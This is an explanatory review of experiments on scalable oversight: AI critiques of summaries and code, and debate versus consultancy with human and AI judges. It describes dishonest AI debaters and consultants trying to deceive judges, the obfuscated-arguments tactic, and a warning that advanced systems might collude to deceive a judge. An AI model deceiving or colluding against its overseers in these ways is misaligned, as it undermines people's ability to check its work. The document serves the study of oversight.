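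The preprint describes a small group of ten people who answered the same questions with web search alone. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as the people who had GPT-4's answer, but their scores varied much more. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while the worst two scored 50% and 58%. In the group that saw GPT-4's answers without guidance, most people scored close to 74%, and a judge who accepted every answer would have scored 75%. Seeing the answer seems to have moved the scores of both stronger and weaker participants towards the model's own accuracy. This evidence is only suggestive, because the search-only group had just ten people and the researchers had not assigned them at random.

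Unlike the preprint's abstract, the published abstract says that the null results apply only to the simple methods and settings tested, and "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". Every question had two options, nearly all the judges were unfamiliar with the subject matter, and neither experiment tested a debate with several rounds. The confirmation bias might be weaker with expert judges or with answers that are easier to check. Recchia and colleagues nevertheless recommend open consultancy as a baseline for future studies. They knew of no published test in which another oversight method had beaten it with human judges and a leading model as the adviser.

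## Do written critiques help people find flaws?

In a conversation, the judge has to know what to ask. A written critique names a particular fault, so the judge only has to check it. This should help if confirming an error is easier than finding one. In two OpenAI experiments, from 2022 and 2024, people who received AI critiques reported more real flaws than people who worked alone, but also made more false complaints. When the same research teams asked people to choose the better of two answers, AI critiques made no reliable difference.

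### How a critic is trained

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model both to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. Paid workers first wrote questions about short texts and answered them, and the researchers trained a model on the answers. The workers then criticised that model's summaries, and later marked which of the model's own critiques were valid and helpful. The final model learned all these tasks together by imitating the workers' examples. One summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

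The researchers deliberately used one model to both write and critique summaries, because any knowledge it could use to write a summary should also be available when it critiqued one. The model would critique even a perfect summary if asked, so they also trained it to estimate how likely a worker was to find each critique helpful.

### The 2022 experiment

Workers read a summary and listed as many faults as they could, with no time limit. The summaries came from the model, from people writing honestly, or from people who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot. Workers judged each kind with or without help, and for a given question, a different worker took each of these six conditions.

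Workers with help saw up to eight model critiques, with duplicates removed. The critiques were sorted by estimated helpfulness, and workers could see the estimates. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which people found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
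| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of people's critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The planted flaws provide the strongest evidence, because the person who hid each one could check whether others had found it. The difference of 18 percentage points is about two and a half times its standard error. The same person also judged whether the other critiques were valid, and the share that were valid hardly changed. This suggests the workers were not simply accepting whatever the model wrote.

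The share of invalid critiques stayed roughly steady, but people wrote more critiques with help, so they also made more mistakes. The figures imply that invalid critiques rose by about 70%, from about 0.23 per summary without help to 0.39 with it. Valid critiques rose by a little over half.

Most of the critiques that assisted workers submitted came from the model, and workers edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used. With assistance, the number of faults they found rose most for minor faults, especially omissions, but they also found more major and critical ones. In an earlier trial, workers found 0.74 faults per summary without help, 1.06 with four model critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case. Adding supporting quotations saved them just under a minute but did not help them find more faults. Highlighting the words that a critique shared with the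 text saved almost as much time.

The workers could do the task well themselves, so this was not a sandwiching experiment. The model had learned to criticise from the same pool of workers, and Saunders and colleagues describe its effect as making them more careful. That extra care is useful, but it doesn't show that critiques would help people judge work beyond their own ability.

### CriticGPT

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied a harder task, checking computer code written by ChatGPT. The critic, CriticGPT, was a model from the GPT-4 family trained by reinforcement learning on human rankings of critiques, whereas the 2022 model had learned by imitation.

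Critiques of ordinary code are hard to rank because the person ranking them may not know what is wrong with the code. The researchers therefore paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. When they later ranked critiques of the same code, they knew at least one problem that a good critique had to mention.

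The team tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on natural ones that an earlier rater had caught. The natural bugs were less severe. They were also easier to find, partly because a person had already found each one. Reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. Reviewers with AI help opened a form that already contained CriticGPT's critique. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own. Other contractors then compared critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them.

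CriticGPT alone caught substantially more planted bugs than unaided reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers writing fewer comments, but also to their being unfamiliar with some software libraries and to some bugs being difficult. For natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to unaided reviewers' critiques 63% of the time, and preferred assisted reviewers' critiques to unaided reviewers' critiques 60% of the time.

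Reviewers assisted by CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone. They reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT, because they deleted some of the ones it produced, but more than reviewers who worked without it.

### Real bugs and invented ones

The precision of a critique is the share of its points that are correct, and its recall is the share of the real flaws that it mentions. Both are hard to measure without a complete list of flaws. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), for example, counts how many of an AI critique's points match points in a set of human critiques. It divides that count by the number of AI points to get precision and by the number of human points to get recall, so a real flaw that the people missed lowers the AI's precision. Using planted bugs avoids part of this problem.

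Longer critiques tend to find more of the real flaws, but a larger share of the flaws they report are false. McAleese and colleagues controlled this tradeoff with a search procedure. It made CriticGPT quote a piece of the code and comment on it, kept the most promising of several attempts, and repeated the process until it had 28 candidate critiques. It then chose the candidate with the best combination of predicted quality and number of quoted passages. Giving more weight to the number of passages produced critiques that caught more bugs but also invented more. Assisted reviewers achieved a better balance of caught and invented bugs than CriticGPT at any of these settings. The researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

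Later work suggests that asking AI reviewers for a critique can lead them to make more false complaints. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six AI reviewers wrongly rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict. The rate rose to 14.0% when they also had to explain the verdict, and to 16.0% when they had to both explain it and propose a fix. A critic that must comment on every answer has even more opportunity to find fault with good work.

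False complaints matter less if the true ones are important enough. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The top-rated human reviewer's points were correct 92.3% of the time. The AI reviewers' points were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often, but the AI reviewers raised more significant issues.

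Large numbers of false complaints can overwhelm the people who check them. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the software project curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. The paper also describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to look for objections, all agreed that a nonexistent security flaw was real. A single practical test exposed the mistake. Agreement among critics is therefore weak evidence that a flaw is real, at least when the critics are similar models.

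### Does finding more flaws mean judging better?

Suppose a judge must accept or reject 100 answers, 20 of which are flawed. Suppose also that critiques lead the judge to reject 50% more flawed answers, but also twice as many sound ones.

| | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without critiques | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 82 |
| With critiques | 15 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 79 |

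The judge finds more flaws but makes worse decisions overall. If half of the answers were flawed and the judge rejected the same shares of flawed and sound answers, accuracy would instead rise from 70% to 77.5%. The planted-flaw test in the 2022 experiment used only misleading summaries, so it measured only the first column of this table.

The fall in ratings from 5.6 to 4.9 is equally hard to interpret. People may have been too generous before, or the critiques may have made them too harsh. If every rating had fallen by the same 0.7 points, the order of the summaries would not have changed, and a training method that learns from comparisons would have gained nothing. If the critiques had improved people's judgement, ratings would have had to fall further for bad summaries than for good ones.

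CriticGPT's best-known result has a similar weakness. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on mostly non-code ChatGPT training answers that one worker had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second worker reviewed the answer while able to see the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second worker agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second workers rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

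These percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only the answers the critic flagged, while the 6% covers flawless-rated answers in general. If the critic had flagged a quarter of the answers, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the total. The critic would still have saved work by directing people to the right quarter, but it would have found no more bad answers than an ordinary second review of everything. The second worker's agreement also doesn't prove there was a flaw, since a persuasive false critique could lower a rating too.

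Both teams also tried to measure judgement more directly, and reported the results in their appendices. Saunders and colleagues first had people compare summaries, much as they do when training a model. They treated the combined view of five unaided people as the correct answer and tested whether critiques made a single person more accurate. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement. The improvement from the model's critiques was small and could have been due to chance, though they did make comparisons faster. The team dropped this task because detecting an effect took too much labelling, and switched to having people list faults, partly because it expected an effect to be easiest to detect there.

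The human critiques helped, which shows that people could use this form of help and that the test could detect a benefit. The model's critiques were probably not good enough. However, the test may have understated their value. If a critique revealed a flaw that the five unaided people had missed, a judge who acted on it would have been marked wrong.

McAleese and colleagues ran a test with objectively correct answers. For each difficult programming problem, they paired a solution that passed the problem's automatic tests with one that failed. Contractors saw an AI critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to decide which one worked, but could not run the code. The researchers report "broadly negative results", with a small improvement that was not statistically significant. They suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had asked ChatGPT for many solutions to find problems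 hard enough to challenge the contractors, while the critic made only one attempt at each critique. The critic was also an early version that did not use the search procedure.

These two tests show that a critic may help people list more flaws yet still be too weak to change which answer they choose. Both tests used weaker critics than a developer could build today, so the results don't rule out that critiques can improve decisions.

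Neither team trained a new model on the assisted judgements to see whether it turned out better. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would improve the training data, but warned that critics could introduce consistent biases. Random mistakes by different raters partly cancel out over many examples, but if every rater makes the same mistake because they all read the same critic, a model can learn to exploit it.

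There is some evidence that shared AI help can distort labels in this way. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some with labels suggested by an AI. The suggestions moved people's labels towards the AI's and made them more confident, but not faster. AI models appeared much more accurate when the researchers scored them against the assisted labels instead of unaided ones. Critiques could have a smaller effect than suggested labels, but the danger is the same for anyone who uses assisted judgements to test a model.

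### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

A critique helps only if the AI can put the problem into words. Saunders and colleagues asked whether a model can tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. A judge who relied on such a model's critiques would miss some of the flaws the model can detect. A second model trained to satisfy that judge could then learn to produce those flaws.

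To measure the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them, the researchers had a model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. The first method used the model's own estimate of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. If the first method picks better summaries than the second, the model can detect more flaws than it can explain.

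The model detected more flaws in summaries than it could explain, and the gap did not shrink with larger models. Showing people eight critiques instead of one narrowed the gap but did not close it. Among artificial tasks with known answers, the same was true of logic puzzles, but the model explained more than it detected on addition and a school reading test. One reason is that a person checked the critiques, while the detection method had no such help.

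A gap doesn't prove that the model has detected a specific fault it cannot describe. It may be responding to a writing style associated with poor summaries. McAleese and colleagues found another problem with using detection as the standard. They trained a separate model to detect whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Among the 10% of cases where this detector was most confidently wrong, the critic still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A model's failure to detect a flaw therefore doesn't show that a similar model couldn't explain it. The team left the question to future work.

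In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had AI critics examine each step of AI agents' work on customer-service requests and data-analysis tasks. Three professional data scientists, each with over ten years of experience, then checked 1,131 steps that the critics had flagged as mistaken.

| Experts' assessment | Number of flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right step and sound explanation | 555 | 49% |
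| Right step but poor explanation | 289 | 26% |
| No error at that step | 287 | 25% |

About a third of the flags that pointed to a real error came with a wrong or inadequate explanation. A judge who checked the explanation carefully might reject it and then overlook the error, while one who accepted the flag without checking would be right that there was an error but could learn a wrong explanation for it.

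More reasoning improved the critiques. When one model was set to reason at length instead of briefly, the share of its flags that gave a sound explanation of a real error rose from 35% to 58%, and the share that were false alarms fell from 41% to 16%. The experts checked only flagged steps, so the study measures the critics' precision but doesn't measure how many errors they missed. The critics were freely downloadable models, so the strongest systems may do better.

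### Later trials with people

AI critics are more widely used now, but few trials have tested the people who read their critiques. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the missing test because it scored people on exam questions with known answers. The 32 participants had university degrees, and the questions covered mathematics and advanced English. People answered alone, after seeing two AI answers, or after seeing those answers and two AI critiques comparing them. In a final condition, they also saw critiques of those critiques. The AI was a smaller or larger version of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model.

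| | Alone | Two AI answers | Answers and critiques | Further critiques added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Wen and colleagues see these results as encouraging because people who judged the AI's work were mostly more accurate than the AI had been at the previous stage. But most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. Adding the first critiques changed accuracy by +3.1, +1.6, +7.8 and −3.1 percentage points in the four cases. With 64 questions in each test, that is a net gain of six correct answers out of 256, which could easily be chance. Further critiques led to a net loss of one correct answer. Average confidence rose in three of the four cases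 when people saw the first critiques, most clearly in mathematics with the smaller model, where it went from 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5.

There appears to be no published trial from 2025 or 2026 that gives people critiques of AI-written code and scores their reviews against known bugs. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which surveyed reviewers of AI-written code changes, still lists controlled studies of automation bias and calibration as future work. Other studies of AI-assisted review measure different outcomes, such as speed. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), AI explanations cut the average time to check an automatic bug warning from about ten minutes to three, but this doesn't show whether people's decisions became more accurate.

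The closest available evidence comes from an experiment on code written by people rather than AI. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 short programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Some developers started with no review and others with one by ChatGPT, which had found 42% of the planted problems on average. Both groups found a median of 50%. Developers who started with ChatGPT's review were neither faster nor more confident. They reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor.

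If developers had searched as thoroughly as before and added ChatGPT's findings to their own, they should have found far more than half of the problems. The expected share is 1 − (0.50 × 0.58), or 71%, if the two sets of findings were independent, but this is a rough estimate because people and ChatGPT probably notice many of the same problems. The developers' behaviour also suggests that they searched less. They kept 89% of ChatGPT's points on average and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. Together, their reviews covered 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for developers without help. The study was small, and its estimate of the effect on finding planted problems is compatible with either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

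In a third condition, developers received a review that they believed an AI had written and that listed every planted problem. They kept nearly all of its points and so found nearly all the problems, but they saved no time because they had to understand and check each comment. This shows that people will use an accurate critique, but not whether they would reject an inaccurate one, because the review contained no false claims.

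A much smaller trial also suggests that a shared critique can make people's ratings more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Nobody knows which ratings were more accurate, but the four similar ones provide less information than four independent ratings would.

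Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's critique only after they have submitted their own comments. Reviewers would then still find faults by themselves, and the critique could add others. Reviewers may not prefer this order, however. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at a Swedish company tried one tool that began with an AI review and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred to start with the AI's review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

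## Does debate help a judge who knows less than the debaters?

A judge who reads a mistaken critique has to notice the mistake alone, but in a debate each side has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. In experiments where only the debaters could read the relevant text, people usually judged more accurately after a debate than after questioning a single adviser. But that adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, which made it easy for debate to do better. When judges could read the text too, or there was no text to hide, debate helped much less reliably.

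### The argument for debate

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Each debater wins by getting the judge to choose its answer, so making a claim that the opponent can refute hurts its chances. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that this rewards honesty only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If a debater can win by confusing the judge or dragging out the argument, it has an incentive to do that instead.

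A simple case shows why lying might be harder. Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one number. The debater with the wrong total has to state what each half of the list adds up to. If those two figures don't add up to the claimed total, the judge can see the mistake. If they do, the debater can choose which figure is wrong, but at least one must be, and the opponent points to it. The debaters then split that half in the same way. After ten splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge looks up.

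Irving and his co-authors made the general argument by analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), they argued that a judge with limited computing time could correctly answer any question in a class called PSPACE if both debaters played perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take an enormous amount of time.

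The argument assumes that the honest debater can always find the false step. In a 2020 post, Beth Barnes described what happens when they can't, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater presents a long chain of plausible steps without knowing which one is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say where the argument fails. If one step in a hundred is false, a judge who checks one step at random will find nothing wrong 99% of the time. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a modified form called prover-estimator debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains that this form aims to reduce the risk of obfuscated arguments.

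The argument also depends on the debaters being real opponents. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced systems might instead work together to deceive the judge.

Experiments with people have tested a looser form of debate, in which the judge reads the whole exchange instead of settling one small dispute at the end. Most have used questions about short stories, where a debater who knows the story can often disprove a lie by quoting a line from it. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments.

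### One debate, round by round

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) includes the transcript of a debate about a science-fiction story that the judge could not read. The question was who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters. Both answers described her as a friend and neighbour who goes on a hike with a boy called Eddie. In the correct answer, they search for uranium, find no radioactivity and eat lunch. In the false one, Eddie teaches her about isotopes on the hike.

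Two copies of the same AI model had the full story, and each argued for a different answer. They wrote at the same time in each of three rounds, so they could respond only to earlier rounds. A program compared every marked quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The judge saw matches in green and other quotations in yellow.

In the first round, the honest debater quoted Eddie's remark that there must be uranium nearby and his suggestion that they eat their sandwiches and go home. The dishonest debater quoted a passage in which Eddie explains how scientists make elements radioactive, and presented it as part of the hike.

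In the second round, the honest debater replied that this conversation took place at dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. The dishonest debater quoted another of Eddie's explanations. In the third round, the honest debater repeated the point about timing. The dishonest debater then claimed instead that Eddie taught Teena throughout the story, and quoted a line about him telling her his dream. The judge chose the correct answer with 85% confidence.

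The passage about isotopes was in the story, so checking the quotation could not expose the lie. The opponent exposed it by showing where the passage came from. In consultancy, the judge has to get this kind of information out of the adviser. In another of the published transcripts, a consultant argued that a character, Conners, was angry because a senator had reprimanded him. The judge asked twice for a passage showing this, and the consultant eventually admitted to relying on inference. The judge then assigned the correct answer a probability of 85%. The questioning worked because the claim was specific enough to ask about. A judge who didn't know that Eddie's lesson took place at dinner might never have thought to ask.

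### When judges could look at the story

The first two experiments in this line of research found no benefit from debate. In both, people wrote the arguments, and the judges could look at the story only for a limited time. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions from the reading test QuALITY. Each argument was at most 500 characters and came with up to three short quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

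The 194 judges were recruited online and had 90 seconds per question. Some had only the story, some also had the quotations for both answers, and some had the arguments as well. Judges were least accurate with only the story and most accurate with the story and quotations. Adding the arguments gave no clear benefit. A quarter of those who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments, but these judges were no more or less accurate than the others.

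One possible reason was that the writers had not responded to each other. The same team tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) by adding a counter-argument to each side. They also chose the 16 best of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
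| With arguments added | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| With arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to answer only when they were sure, judges who saw arguments were wrong about as often as those who didn't. With only 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the results show no sign of a benefit.

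These results don't rule out that debate helps a judge who depends on it. The judges had quotations for both sides and could check them in the story, so the arguments could add little. Reading the arguments also took time that judges could have spent on the story.

### Skilled human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from the judges. They recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 members of the student debate team and six of the researchers, who took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be checked quotation. A consultant working alone could write and quote twice as much, so that judges saw the same amount per round in both formats.

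The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* notes that Michael and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier null results to longer debates, questions from the judge and the fact that the judge could not read the story at all.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Human debaters or consultants | 84% | 74% |
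| AI debaters or consultants (GPT-4) | 78% | 80% |

The ten-point advantage with human debaters was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The comparison was also imperfectly controlled, because the team added consultancy several months after it started collecting debates, and the participants changed over that time. An appendix to the paper reports partial checks for such problems. With GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, debate had no detectable advantage.

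Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at lying. When it argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that catching the AI in a clumsy lie gave judges strong evidence that its answer was wrong, while an honest AI could never fully remove their doubts. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. About 35% of the material it quoted in debates was repeated from earlier turns, compared with 3% for people. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how well current ones would debate or deceive.

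Debates were also shorter, taking 2.7 rounds on average and revealing 3.5% of the story, while human consultancies took 4.0 rounds and revealed 5.8%. Judges in debates therefore did better with less evidence, probably because a claim is more credible when a well-informed opponent could have refuted it but didn't.

Michael and colleagues also gave judges a score that took account of their confidence. It was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each additional round. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1. The average score was −0.89 in human debates, −1.24 in human consultancies, −1.20 in AI debates and −1.16 in AI consultancies. Outside human debates, judges would have scored better on average by stopping immediately at 50%, even though they chose the right answer 74% to 80% of the time. Both confident mistakes and the penalty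 for extra rounds lowered their scores. A judge who gave the correct answer a 5% chance would score about −4.3.

Judges made different mistakes in debate and consultancy. In 52% of the human consultancies they got wrong, they failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater did not use important evidence when it was needed. In a third of the debates they got wrong, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or just after switching sides, so nobody could challenge the judge's final reasoning. Better debaters and more patient judges could prevent many debate errors, but a more skilled consultant would be better at hiding evidence.

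### More persuasive AI debaters

Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, which wrote 16 drafts of every argument. A model without access to the story then chose the draft most likely to persuade the judge. From an initial 30 people, the researchers selected 21 human judges for how well they agreed with one another and explained their answers. The judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions and received no feedback on whether they were right.

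| | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| AI judges | 76% | 54% | 48% |

All the questions had two options, so guessing would give 50%. The 60% for people without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions, because nobody could judge the same story twice. Debate's 28-point gain over no help is therefore approximate, but debate and consultancy were compared on the same set of questions, and debate's advantage was statistically significant. Debate had this advantage whether people read a finished transcript or asked their own questions. Asking questions did not make people more accurate in debates.

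People's confidence was also more useful after debates than after consultancies. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the debate questions, and they got 94% of those right. Combining up to six people's judgements, with more weight given to more confident ones, raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each person read a newly generated debate, so combining judgements may have compensated for weak debates as well as judges' mistakes.

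Khan and colleagues created 20 debaters of varying skill to see what happens as debaters improve. They varied the model and the number of drafts, and sometimes had another model suggest improvements. They then ran a tournament and rated the debaters by how often an AI judge chose their answers, whether or not those answers were correct.

AI judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. In debates, greater persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. In consultancy, it helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, perhaps because the models were already good at arguing for true answers and had more room to improve at arguing for false ones.

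This finding matters because AI developers expect models to become more persuasive. If the finding holds generally, debate would become a better form of supervision as models improve, while advice from a single model would become more dangerous. But the evidence for this trend comes almost entirely from AI judges. Khan and colleagues ran a small check with human judges and two weaker debaters. The judges were less accurate than people were in any of the team's experiments with GPT-4 models. Results were very similar for the two debaters, even though AI judges rated one far above the other, so people and AI models may find different things persuasive.

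Michael and colleagues saw the same pattern with human judges. When people replaced GPT-4 as the debaters and consultants, the judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Neither change was statistically significant by itself.

In another test by Khan and colleagues, AI judges were less accurate when debaters could make arguments but not use quotations, and much more accurate when debaters could use only quotations. Free argument gave the dishonest side more ways to mislead. Parrish and colleagues had similarly found that people judged best with quotations and no arguments. Much of debate's value may therefore come from having opponents search the text for evidence on each side. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without checkable evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story.

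### A stronger baseline than an assigned consultant

Michael and colleagues had consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time. They meant this to represent the worst case of training on human feedback, in which judges can't tell true answers from false ones and models learn only to sound right. This is a reasonable test if the worry is deliberate deception, but it is less suitable for deciding whether debate would make judgements more accurate in practice, because a capable model choosing its own answer would usually be right far more than half the time.

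Their results show how much this matters. If half of the human consultants were dishonest and judges caught 60% of them, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time with honest consultants. Let *q* be the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the right answer. Then

accuracy with consultancy = 88*q* + 60(1 − *q*) = 60 + 28*q*

At *q* = 0.5 this gives 74%. It reaches 84%, the accuracy of human debate, when *q* is about 0.86. Michael and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable accuracy on these questions is about 92.5%, so a judge who simply believed an honest and careful reader with unlimited time to read the story would be more accurate than one using debate, by more than eight points.

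In practice, judges would probably trust a usually reliable consultant more, which would raise their accuracy when the consultant is right and lower it when the consultant is wrong. Debate could then be better at exposing lies without producing more correct answers overall.

Open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend, is the fairer baseline for overall accuracy, but none of these experiments with human judges used it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested it with AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Their debaters and consultants were mainly Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. They also tested open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model would have given by itself and the other opposes it.

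In open consultancy, judges were equally likely to believe the consultant whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer, so their accuracy depended on the consultant's. In open debate, judges were slightly less accurate than in open consultancy when the debater had chosen correctly, but much better at noticing when it had chosen wrongly.

This is the trade-off between overall accuracy and error detection again. Suppose debate lowers the judge's accuracy by 3 percentage points when the model is right and raises it by 30 when the model is wrong. Debate then improves overall accuracy only if the model is wrong more than 1 time in 11. Someone who wants to catch a deceptive model might still prefer debate when errors are rarer than that.

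### What remains when nothing is hidden

When only the debaters can see the text, a judge working without them is easy to outperform. A better test gives the judge the same material, so the debaters can help only by reasoning better or knowing more. Kenton and colleagues compared the two situations using 128 questions from each of nine sets.

| | Judges | Was a text hidden? | Debate compared with the judge alone | Debate compared with an assigned consultant |
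|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, both experiments | People | No, but time was limited | No gain over quotations | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Yes | Not tested | Better |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | People | Yes | Not tested | No clear difference |
| Khan and colleagues, main experiments | People and AI | Yes | Better | Better |
| Kenton and colleagues, reading questions | AI | Yes | Better | Better |
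| Kenton and colleagues, other questions | AI | No | Small gain or none, at best | Better |

On reading questions, judges were more accurate with debate than when they answered alone without the article, but not more accurate than when they answered alone with it. On questions in mathematics, logic, science and other subjects, debate had a small advantage or none over asking the judge directly, even when the judge was moderately weaker than the debaters. Debate beat the assigned consultant on every set of questions, so the consultant is an easier baseline to beat than the judge answering directly.

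Khan and colleagues had found this problem in earlier tests. On nine of ten standard tests, GPT-4 did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered directly. Debates between copies of GPT-4 also failed to help Claude 2, a weaker model from Anthropic. One difficulty was that the debaters often gave up when they had to defend a false answer in subjects such as mathematics. Khan and colleagues also suspected that the weaker judge could not make good use of the arguments. Kenton and colleagues add that developers train models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for them, and people might do better.

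Elasky and colleagues investigated when debate helps AI judges that have access to all the information. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. Another copy of the same model, the critic, decided whether to agree and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic.

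The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. A judge who accepted everything would score badly even if most solutions were correct. They also examined samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked the work: consultancy | Judge checked the work: debate |
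|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped significantly in the first three pairs and had no significant effect in the other two. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, so its size is uncertain.

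A stronger debater doesn't always help the judge. All five debaters could solve more problems than their judges, but only the three in the successful pairs were better than their unaided judges at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The other two were about as good as their judges at this, so the judges had nothing to gain by listening to them.

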